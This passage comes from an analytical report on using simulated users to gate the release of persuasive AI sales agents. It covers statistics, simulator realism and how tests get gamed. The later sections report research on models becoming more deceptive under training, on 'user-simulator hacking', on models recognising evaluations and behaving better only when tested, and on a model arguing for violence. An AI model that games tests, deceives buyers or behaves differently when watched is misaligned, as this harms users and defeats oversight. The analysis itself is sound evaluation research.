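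Pairing can reduce the required number of games even more. The evaluator gives the agent and the baseline the same buyers, products and random seed, so that a difficult buyer or a run of bad products affects both. If the two results have a correlation of *r*, the required number of games is multiplied by 1 − *r*. The example then needs about 1,500 games per arm instead of 3,000 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 300 with a correlation of 0.9.

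Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. Most of the correlations between paired runs were above 0.9. The estimated change in wealth inequality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was −0.039. Treating the runs as independent gave a confidence interval from −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero, while pairing them gave an interval from −0.052 to −0.027, which does not.

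Pairing runs on a shared seed will probably help less when the simulation is a conversation between language models. Once the agent and the baseline say different things, the buyer's replies diverge too, and the shared seed no longer controls much. Some commercial models also give different answers to identical requests, even on settings that should remove randomness. If the agent's and baseline's results were negatively correlated, pairing would make the estimate less precise, so it makes sense to measure the correlation in a small trial first.

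*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps because the number of problems is fixed. A simulation can create new buyers, so repeated conversations with the same buyer are less useful unless the evaluator wants to know about a particular person or situation.

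### What more data cannot fix

All of these calculations assume that error is random and shrinks as the number of games grows, but some errors stay the same size. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studies evaluations in which one language model judges another's answers. In a safety benchmark, most of the uncertainty came from the choice of judge. Ordinary standard errors leave out this uncertainty, and they were 53% to 70% too small in the safety benchmark and a test on political ideology. As the number of test items grows, the confidence interval narrows around the chosen judge's result and becomes less likely to contain the right answer.

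The model that plays the buyers is a similar choice. Suppose that the measured welfare difference varies between buyer models with a standard deviation of 0.02. Even after a million games, a gate that uses one buyer model then has a margin of error of at least 1.645 × 0.02, or 0.033, which is larger than the tolerance. Using ten models would reduce the margin to about 0.010. Similarly, Messing found that using three judges and three versions of the prompt cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost, while a design costing 120 times as much cut it by only another 5%.

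Using a variety of models doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction, for instance if they all resist sales pitches that fool real buyers. Li and Tao warn that a simulation can be internally consistent and still mislead about the world, and that details such as the wording of a persona can decide the result.

The simulator gap is the difference between an agent's effect on simulated people and its effect on real people. Suppose an agent does no harm to simulated buyers but lowers real buyers' welfare by 0.03, above the tolerance of 0.02. This agent would pass the gate about 12% of the time with 100 games per arm, 80% of the time with 3,000, and almost every time with 30,000.

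## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

Both the size and the direction of the simulator gap matter. Let *G* be the welfare difference in the simulation minus the welfare difference among real people:

*G* = *D*<sub>simulated</sub> − *D*<sub>real</sub>

If *G* is positive, the agent looks safer in the simulation than it is, and the gate may pass an agent it should block. If *G* is negative, the agent looks more harmful than it is, and the gate may block an acceptable one.

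Some simulation errors cancel out when the agent is compared with the baseline, such as simulated buyers wasting 20 cents per purchase whoever advises them. Errors in how gullible the buyers are don't cancel, because gullibility costs buyers a lot, but only when the agent lies. Most published studies compare how simulated and real people behave with the same agent, not how much a bad agent changes their results, so they provide only indirect evidence about *G*.

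### Persuasion games

The closest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which uses data from 210 people who played hotel customers in a mobile app game. In each round, an automated travel agent had seven reviews of a hotel, with their scores, and showed the customer the text of one. The customer won by going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, while the travel agent won whenever the customer went. The six travel agents included an honest one and a "greedy" one that always showed the best review. The researchers then had five language models play the customer, with personas such as an optimist or someone who cares about the room.

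Researchers trained a small prediction program on either real or simulated customers and tested it on the choices of other real customers. The program did better when trained on at least 512 customers simulated by the best of the five models than when trained on 110 real ones. With 4,096 simulated customers, it predicted 79.1% of choices correctly, and it did particularly well on customers facing the greedy agent, the kind of seller a welfare gate should catch.

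The choice of model mattered a lot. Three of the five models produced less useful data than a crude imitation of a customer based only on how positive the current review sounded, with no memory of earlier rounds. The most useful simulated customers reacted like people to earlier events, such as a glowing review that had led them to a bad hotel. Reacting like people to the tone of the current review didn't help. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that a simulation of dishonest sellers depends on how buyers behave after being deceived.

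The researchers repeated the test with persuasion games from *GLEE*. A program trained on about 1,000 games between language models predicted human buyers' decisions better than one trained on 72 games with human buyers, when it was given data from at least four earlier rounds.

These results are encouraging, but predicting choices is easier than measuring welfare. Suppose real buyers accept 70% of a dishonest seller's recommendations of worthless $1 products, and simulated buyers accept 90%. A program trained on either group would predict a purchase every time and be right 70% of the time, but the simulation would overstate the buyers' loss by 20 cents per recommendation. For a gate, calibration matters more, meaning whether the predicted probabilities are right on average. Shapira and colleagues found that simulated data from all five models did worse than human data on this measure. In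 the *GLEE* test, they scored only how well the program ranked likely purchases above unlikely ones, which a constant overestimate wouldn't affect.

Data from real people largely fixed the problem. Fine-tuning a small model on the 110 real customers and using it to simulate new ones raised accuracy to 80.1%. Adding the same 110 customers to the simulated data did not change accuracy but nearly halved the calibration error, from 0.15 to 0.08.

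*GLEE* also reports large, systematic differences between human and model players, with people doing better in persuasion games. If that is true of buyers in particular, simulated buyers lose more to a deceptive seller than real ones would. *G* would then be negative, and the gate would be too strict.

### Relying on an AI's answer

The results of a replication from October 2026 are less favourable. In the original experiment, called Rel-A.I., 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer to a question, worded with strong, moderate or weak confidence, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, put the same 90 questions to language models playing the user. The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on answers about law.

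| Who decides | Strong confidence | Weak confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 83% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B | 8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0% |
| Phi 3.5 | 86% | 69% |

A hypothetical agent gives only wrong legal answers. Relying on one costs the user $1, and looking up the right answer costs nothing. The release test blocks the agent if users lose, on average, over 50 cents more than they would with no agent. If the agent sounds confident, real people would lose 83 cents on average, so the test should block it, but with Qwen 7B as the simulated user it would measure a loss of 8 cents and pass it. If the agent sounds unsure, real people would lose only 7 cents, but a test with Phi 3.5 would measure 69 cents and block it. The same test can therefore be too lenient or too strict depending on which model simulates the user, and a developer who can choose the model can pick one that gives the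 verdict they want.

Larger models, tested with a different method, were still far off. The best of them, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Qwen 72B put the conditions in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but missed the rates by 30.9 points. Mistral Small also misjudged the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points on average. Assuming the subject makes no difference gives a smaller error, 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that two human studies of this size would differ by about 3.5 points.

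The study is clearly limited by its small human sample and its models, which are well behind the current ones. The original researchers also didn't publish which question had which wording, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the assignment. However, other work has similar findings. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared models with people in a survey experiment on how accurate claims seem. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model and didn't consistently match the size in people. Knowing the direction may be enough to decide what to study next, but a release gate also needs the size, because it compares the amount of harm with a tolerance.

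### Evidence from other tasks

More researchers have checked simulated users in customer service, where the agent is trying to help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks from a standard benchmark. They gave the same tasks, with the same AI agent, to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

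The simulated users were too easy to deal with. They were polite and wordy, gave all the relevant information at the start and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Real customers wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulated ones tended to change the subject politely.

This error could make a persuasive agent look either more or less harmful than it is. A cooperative buyer probably accepts bad recommendations too readily, which makes a dishonest seller look worse. But the simulated users also rated conversations more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the rating scale, and its answers showed far more willingness to use the agent again. If a gate measured welfare by such ratings, and the simulated users were equally generous to a pushy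 agent and an honest one, *D* would not show the harm.

Better models and better instructions may not make simulated users more realistic. Outside the GPT family, stronger models weren't reliably more realistic, and four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users did no better. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. It moved some behaviour closer to people's, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the error in predicting the agent's success rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The persona experiment was small and used only one model, so a better persona might still work.

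Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used shopping tasks from the same benchmark. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 tasks, chosen to range from very hard to very easy for an agent in simulation. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, its success rate with Americans was 30.8%, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, the rate was only 39.0%. Some of this difference could be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth.

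The simulation's error also varied between groups. With white speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks and the simulation's average error was 11.7 points. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded in 39.4% of tasks and the average error was 20.3 points. Among these speakers, the agent did worst with people aged 55 and over, succeeding in 33.4% of tasks. If a persuasive agent does most of its damage in a group whose simulated members don't behave like the real ones, the limits for separate groups described earlier won't reveal it.

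Neither study covers relationships that develop over time. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open models in classic experiments on cooperation and bargaining. In one, four players decide over ten rounds how much of their money to put into a shared pool that benefits everyone. People typically start by contributing about half and end at about 15%, as they notice others holding back. Bin Tareaf fixed in advance how close a model had to come to the human average, which is similar to setting a tolerance. In the first round, eight of the 11 models with enough data were close enough. In the last round, none of the 11 were, and seven contributed more than they had in the first.

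If simulated buyers likewise don't lose trust when they should, they will keep paying for bad products after real people would have stopped. In a long test, a threshold on receiver surplus will then probably overstate the harm a dishonest seller would do to people, while a threshold on efficiency will probably understate it.

Some models hardly responded to incentives. In a bargaining game where refusing an offer paid 40 points, one model accepted every offer, even one of only 10 points. A simulated buyer that did this would buy from honest and lying sellers alike, so the measured harm of lying would be zero. Irrelevant details also had large effects. Listing the same two options in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the strongest current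 models. An evaluator can still easily use the same method by swapping the order of "buy" and "don't buy" and checking that the verdict stays the same.

### A human yardstick

A simulated population for testing persuasion has to be checked against results from real people. The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is probably the most useful source of such results so far. It had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who formed opinions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A control group read cards that argued mostly for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of persuading them and, in one condition, explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned against the promoted side switched to it.

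| Topic | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, the instruction to manipulate made the model use many more manipulative cues but didn't significantly increase its effect, though on supplements the effect did increase significantly. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who heard it disparage other groups were more likely to. These are correlations, so the model may have turned to fear and guilt with people who were already resisting.

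An evaluator could put simulated participants through the same conditions. If they respond as real people do, they should be easy to sway on investments and hard to sway on supplements, and more manipulation by the persuading model shouldn't make them change their minds about policy much more often. If they fail on these points, there is little reason to trust them for testing a new agent. Passing would be weaker evidence if the model playing the participants had seen the study during training.

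The researchers also ran the policy conversations with simulated users, whom they instructed to show different levels of knowledge and resistance. When told to manipulate, the model used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its responses to simulated users, compared with 30.3% with real people. When it had only the covert goal, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. The simulator gap therefore arises both because simulated people react differently to the same message and because the agent sends them different messages. The different messages made the agent look worse here, but they could also make an agent look better, for example if it recognised the simulation and behaved well.

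People in India, the UK and the US differed in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. On policy and supplements, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to commit to an action or spend money. A simulated population modelled on Americans could therefore overestimate how often people in India strengthen their beliefs and underestimate how often they act.

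These comparisons combine the people who talked to the AI with those who read cards, so they show that the populations respond differently to persuasion in general, but not necessarily that the AI's additional effect differs. Still, it would be risky to assume that *D* is the same everywhere. Suppose that an agent costs buyers 20 cents in the US and 80 cents in India, and the tolerance is 50 cents. A gate that uses only simulated Americans would pass the agent for both markets. The developer needs a separate simulated population for each country where it plans to release the agent, and evidence that each one is realistic. That evidence may be harder to get outside the US. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulation's average error for people aged 18 to 34 was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indians.

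A simulation's accuracy may also differ between topics. Evidence that it predicts how people buy headphones doesn't show that it predicts how they choose a pension or a medicine.

### The gap in the decision rule

Suppose an evaluator knows that *G* is at most *b*, so that real people lose at most *b* more than simulated ones. To make sure that the real loss stays within the tolerance, the rule has to become:

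Release if the data show that *D*<sub>simulated</sub> > −(*T* − *b*). Otherwise block.

With a tolerance of 50 cents and a *b* of 20 cents, the data must rule out a simulated loss of 30 cents. The sales agent from the opening example has an estimated loss of 30 cents, so it would almost certainly fail, and more simulated buyers wouldn't help.

If *b* is 60 cents, the agent would have to leave simulated buyers at least 10 cents better off than the baseline does. Hardly any agent could do this when the baseline is honest advice. An evaluator who allows for a gap larger than the tolerance will therefore block nearly every agent, and one who ignores the gap will learn little from a pass.

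Finding *b* takes many human participants. In the earlier example, the standard deviation is 0.31 and the tolerance is 0.02. If the evaluator tests one agent and its baseline on 340 real people each, and the results match the simulation perfectly, the true gap between simulated and real results could still be as large as 0.039 because of sampling error. That is nearly twice the tolerance. Showing that the gap is below 0.01 would take about 5,200 people per arm. The simulated test would then need about 11,900 games per arm instead of 3,000, because only half of the tolerance would be left.

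Testing the agent directly would take only about 3,000 people per arm. Measuring the gap for a single agent therefore wastes money if the same trial could have tested the agent. It makes sense only if the result also applies to later agents, so that one large human study can support many simulated tests.

The measured gap between simulated and real people may not apply to a new agent, because its sales technique may exploit a weakness that real people have and simulated people lack. The evaluator could measure the gap for several very different agents, including deliberately deceptive ones, and use the largest value, but a new agent could still exceed it. Uncertainty in *b* also adds a small statistical risk. If *b* has a 5% chance of being too low and the test has a 5% chance of passing an agent at the limit, the total risk of a false pass can be nearly 10%.

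### Correcting the result with a human sample

Instead of allowing for the worst possible gap, an evaluator can estimate it for the agent in question and subtract it. For each arm of the test, the procedure is:

1. Recruit *n* real people and record whatever the simulation uses to describe a person, such as age, budget and preferences.
2. Make a simulated copy of each person, and give the person and the copy the same products and the same agent.
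3. Calculate the average of the human result minus the simulated result over these matched cases.
4. Add this average to the mean of a much larger simulated population of size *N*.

Write *H* for a human result and *S* for a simulated one. The corrected mean and its variance are:

Corrected mean = mean of *S* over *N* simulated people + mean of (*H* − *S*) over *n* matched cases

Variance = Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *S*)/*n*

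The formula assumes that the large simulated population doesn't include the matched copies. The corrected *D* is the difference between the two arms' means, and its variance is the sum of the variances of those means. For example, if the simulated loss is 10 cents and real people in the matched cases lose 15 cents more than their copies, the corrected loss is 25 cents.

The corrected estimate is right on average however unrealistic the simulation is, as long as the recruits are a random sample of the agent's users. A bad simulation only makes the estimate noisier. Simulated people cost little, so *N* can be very large and the first term almost disappears. The precision then depends on how closely each copy follows its original. If *H* and *S* both have variance σ² and their correlation is *r*, then:

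Var(*H* − *S*) = 2σ²(1 − *r*)

This is less than σ², the variance of the human results alone, only if *r* is above 0.5. Below that, the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulation. The evaluator can improve the estimate by multiplying every simulated result by a weight. The best weight in this case is *r*, which lowers the variance per matched case to σ²(1 − *r*²). This is never more than σ². The table shows how many real people each arm needs in the example where a purely human test needs 3,000.

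| Correlation between person and copy | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4,200 | 2,730 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.7 | 1,800 | 1,530 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 570 |

A correlation of 0.9 seems optimistic, because the same person might choose differently on another day, and no simulation can predict that part of the variation. With a more plausible correlation of 0.5, the weighted correction reduces the number of participants needed by a quarter, which is useful but not enough to make a large human trial small.

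Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 paper in *Science*. Papers on simulated participants, including *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), have begun to cite it. No developer appears to have used the method in a release test for a persuasive agent.

The correction also can't cover severe losses, because it needs real people to take part.

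### Measuring attempts instead

Some researchers would avoid simulated people. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a study from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) argue that simulated people are too unrealistic to show whether a belief has changed, and that human experiments are expensive and ethically difficult on harmful topics. They also point out that a persuasion attempt can do damage that no test would measure. For example, an argument for joining a terrorist group may fail with every participant and still persuade one vulnerable person outside the study.

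The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures whether a model tries to persuade. The researchers ask the model to persuade a user of one of 600 claims, from "cake is better than pie" to incitements to kidnapping, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt. Many leading models complied on harmful topics. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, tried to convince a user to attack strangers with a wrench. After the researchers informed Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for the most extreme claims.

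For incitement to murder, measuring attempts is clearly a better test than a welfare gate, because no rate of attempts is acceptable and the harm needn't be measured. It works less well for commercial agents, because a sales agent is supposed to persuade and the question is whether its customers end up worse off. The DeepMind results show that the number of manipulative attempts is a poor guide to their effect.

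APE doesn't fully avoid the simulation problem either, because the model being tested still talks to a simulated user, who holds an opinion and replies. In the DeepMind study, replacing real people with simulated ones more than doubled the rate of manipulative cues, so a count of attempts can also depend on whom the model is talking to. This may matter less in APE, where the model is told to persuade and the test checks whether it complies, than in a test of how often a model manipulates without being asked.

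### Objections to basing decisions on simulations

A broader objection comes from Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. They write about governments that simulate whole populations, such as immigrants responding to a change in enforcement, but much of the argument applies to a release test. They set three conditions:

- Nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.
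- The people whom a simulation represents should help to design, check and interpret it.
- Someone identifiable should be accountable for each important choice, and whoever commissions the simulation shouldn't control its validation.

The last condition is the easiest to apply to a welfare gate, and perhaps the most important. A developer that wants to release an agent has an incentive to pick simulated buyers who resist the agent's sales pitch, and the reliance experiment shows how much the choice of model can change the results. An independent body could choose the simulated population, or at least check it against human data that the developer hasn't seen.

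Luo and colleagues argue that more data won't necessarily help simulate marginalised groups, because historical records reflect past discrimination. They also warn that a provisional figure can become an established baseline once it enters an official record. If a group can't be simulated credibly, they want it left out of the simulation and the exclusion stated prominently. A release test could do this by listing the groups its verdict covers. An agent that passed with only simulated users of working age would then not be approved for use with pensioners.

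Involving people from the simulated groups could reveal errors that statistical checks miss. People who have been in debt may notice that simulated debtors calmly compare interest rates when real ones would take the first loan on offer. But involving them would slow the test down, and someone would have to decide who speaks for each group.

Luo and colleagues' most basic objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't adopt, so they doubt that anyone can validate a simulation by checking its predictions in the usual way. This is less of a problem for persuasive agents, because a developer can randomly assign two sales agents to different customers and compare the outcomes. The objection still fully applies to harms that are too severe to test this way.

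Li and Tao add that a convincing conversation isn't evidence of a realistic decision. A model can play a cautious saver convincingly, explain its reasons well and still choose investments that no cautious saver would. They warn that a simulation can miss real effects and produce false ones. Evaluators should therefore compare simulated people's decisions with those of real people, and give little weight to whether the transcripts sound human.

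### The case for simulation

The main argument for simulation is that it makes frequent testing practical. Akbulut and colleagues needed more than 10,000 people to study one model under two sets of instructions. A developer that changes its agent every few weeks can't repeat a study of that size for each version, but it can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight. Without simulation, most versions would probably never be tested for their effect on people.

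Simulated results can also be more reliable than the human judgement they would replace. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorized their results. Even a flawed simulation may be better than having a few employees guess whether an agent is harmful.

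Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the human trials produce the same ranking of agents and the same main conclusions, the simulated results deserve more trust. A developer testing against a welfare threshold could use simulation to discard bad versions and reserve human trials for the one it wants to release. Agreement between several simulated populations would help, but Zhou and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for the human check.

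For severe harms, where human trials would be unethical, a simulation may be the only experiment available. Its accuracy then depends on whether people who behave like their simulated copies when $1 is at stake also do so when $100,000 is. Records of real fraud cases might help to check this. It seems reasonable to give a failed test more weight than a passed one. If an agent persuades simulated pensioners to hand over their savings, the developer has good reason to hold it back and investigate, whereas the developer learns much less about real pensioners if the simulated ones keep their money.

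## When agents and developers adapt to the test

The gap between an agent's effects on simulated and real people can grow once a welfare test decides which agents are released. Developers can adjust an agent until it does well with the simulated buyers, the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, and releasing it can change the market it operates in. In all three cases, a competent evaluator can pass an agent that harms real people more than the test is meant to allow.

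### Tuning to the simulated buyers

Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a sales agent and releases the one that does best with simulated buyers. The versions vary in how well they serve real buyers, with a standard deviation of 10 cents per purchase. They also vary in how well they suit the simulated buyers' quirks, such as a weakness for long, friendly explanations, with the same standard deviation. If the two are independent, the best version looks about 35 cents better than the average one, but real buyers gain only about 18 cents. If the standard deviation for quirks is 20 cents instead, the best version looks about 56 cents better and real buyers gain only about 11. Running more games doesn't solve this, because a quirk gives the same advantage in every game.

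Training can have the same effect as choosing between versions. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents, uses the term "user-simulator hacking" for cases where the agent learns phrases that draw extra hints or kinder replies from the simulated user, so its score rises without real improvement. Making the simulated users more varied reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if simulated users tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, the agent can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task.

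A developer could also tune to the gate without meaning to. If it tests many versions on real customers and keeps the one with the highest sales among those that pass in simulation, it will favour sales tricks that the gate can't detect because they work on people but not on simulated buyers.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared messages in pairs and chose one from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred.

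"Moloch's Bargain" reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. However, the sales figures combine two training methods, and the election figures combine two models. The increases in deception are also percentages of low starting levels. The table shows matching results for one method, which also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons.

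| Task | Model | Audience preferred the trained model | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

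The audiences were simulated, and the results depended on how they were described. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, the models still learned to misrepresent products, but on average disinformation in the election task did not increase and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. They also tested one model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. The persuasive skill therefore carried over to real people, but the test doesn't show whether they were worse off, because nobody bought anything or found out which claims were false.

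El and Zou trained models to increase sales, votes and engagement, not welfare. If a release test measured welfare by which pitch the simulated buyers preferred, it would count the silicone claim as an improvement if the claim won them over. A test that measured welfare as the product's true value minus its price would count the claim as a loss, but only if the evaluator knew how much the material mattered to each buyer.

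### Recognising the test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that behaved well only during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a low-emission mode. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes, though nobody had planned this.

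Kovařík and colleagues also calculate how much evidence passing a test gives that an AI is trustworthy. Suppose an AI coding assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and an untrustworthy one writes insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls below 1 in 20,000. But if an untrustworthy assistant can recognise tests and always behaves well in them, the chance stays at 50% however many tests it passes.

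Current models often recognise tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning contained references to being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

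A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports signals inside six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. No model showed even weak signs of this awareness in more than 6.1% of its answers.

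The evidence on whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was told that a task was part of a benchmark. The share of attempts in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version it fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being in a test shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

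Models can do better or worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's study tested whether models respected warnings, and all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about did. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other research, in which models that mention a test often behave more safely, though adding or removing such remarks had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

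In a welfare gate, an agent that thinks it is being tested for manipulation might behave better than usual. Suppose it normally costs buyers 80 cents each, but gives honest advice whenever it thinks it is being tested. If it thinks so in 70% of simulated conversations and 10% of real ones, simulated buyers lose 24 cents on average and real buyers lose 72, so the agent passes a gate with a tolerance of 50 cents. If it thinks the test is a sales contest instead, it might push harder than usual, and the gate could block an acceptable agent. Simulated buyers may be especially easy to recognise, since they tend to be more polite and wordy than real ones.

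### The Poisoned Apple effect

A new model can make people worse off even if nobody uses it. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect and demonstrate it with the *GLEE* data. In their example, Alice and Bob must divide a sum of money, and each chooses a language model to bargain on their behalf. A regulator sets the rules of the market to make the split as fair as possible.

1. Alice and Bob can choose from four models. Under the fairest rules, neither side knows how costly delay is for the other. Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and fairness is 1.000.
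2. Alice releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and get 0.51, while Bob would get only 0.40. Fairness would fall to 0.976.
3. To limit the damage, the regulator switches to rules under which both sides know the cost of delay for the other. Fairness is now 0.990.
4. Under the new rules, Alice and Bob both do best with models that were already available. Alice gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

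Alice gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04 because of a model that neither of them uses. The regulator's response makes sense, since Bob would have done worse under the old rules.

Whether a welfare gate would block the fifth model depends on what the evaluator compares. If the evaluator tests the model under the old rules, Bob loses 0.10, so a tolerance of 0.05 blocks it. If the evaluator allows for the change of rules, Bob loses 0.04 and the model passes. If the evaluator examines only the model's conversations after release, the measured harm is zero because the model will have none.

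Shapira and colleagues examined more than 50,000 possible releases in each of several settings. Releases often helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the new model went unused and the regulator changed the rules. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best.

Letting the regulator ban a model can make the effect more common. When the regulator could ban one model, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where it wanted fairness, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion games where it wanted efficiency. The rate rises because the regulator has more options. With eight sets of rules and five models, it can choose from 48 combinations instead of eight, so its best choice after a release may be very different from its best choice before. It may ban an older model instead of the new one. The rate eventually falls when the regulator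 can ban many models.

A welfare gate also restricts models, but it judges each new agent by the harm it causes, whereas this regulator searches for the ban that gives the best result. So the finding is not direct evidence against welfare gates. The study also has only two bargainers, uses 13 older models and includes no data from real markets. It shows that someone could profit from this kind of release, but it doesn't model developers' release decisions or show that anyone has tried.

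### Several agents at once

Testing one agent at a time can miss losses that arise only when many are in use. Suppose buyers compare two shops before buying. If one shop's agent exaggerates, buyers can notice by comparing it with the honest shop, and they lose 10 cents on average. If both agents exaggerate, buyers have no honest advice and lose 80 cents. If the test allows an average loss of up to 50 cents, each agent passes when the evaluator tests it against an honest competitor.

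The evaluator could test the second agent in a market that already contains the first. The additional loss is then 70 cents, so the gate blocks the second agent even though it is identical to the first. This protects buyers but rewards whichever developer releases first. A fairer rule might limit the total loss and make both developers reduce their share of it.

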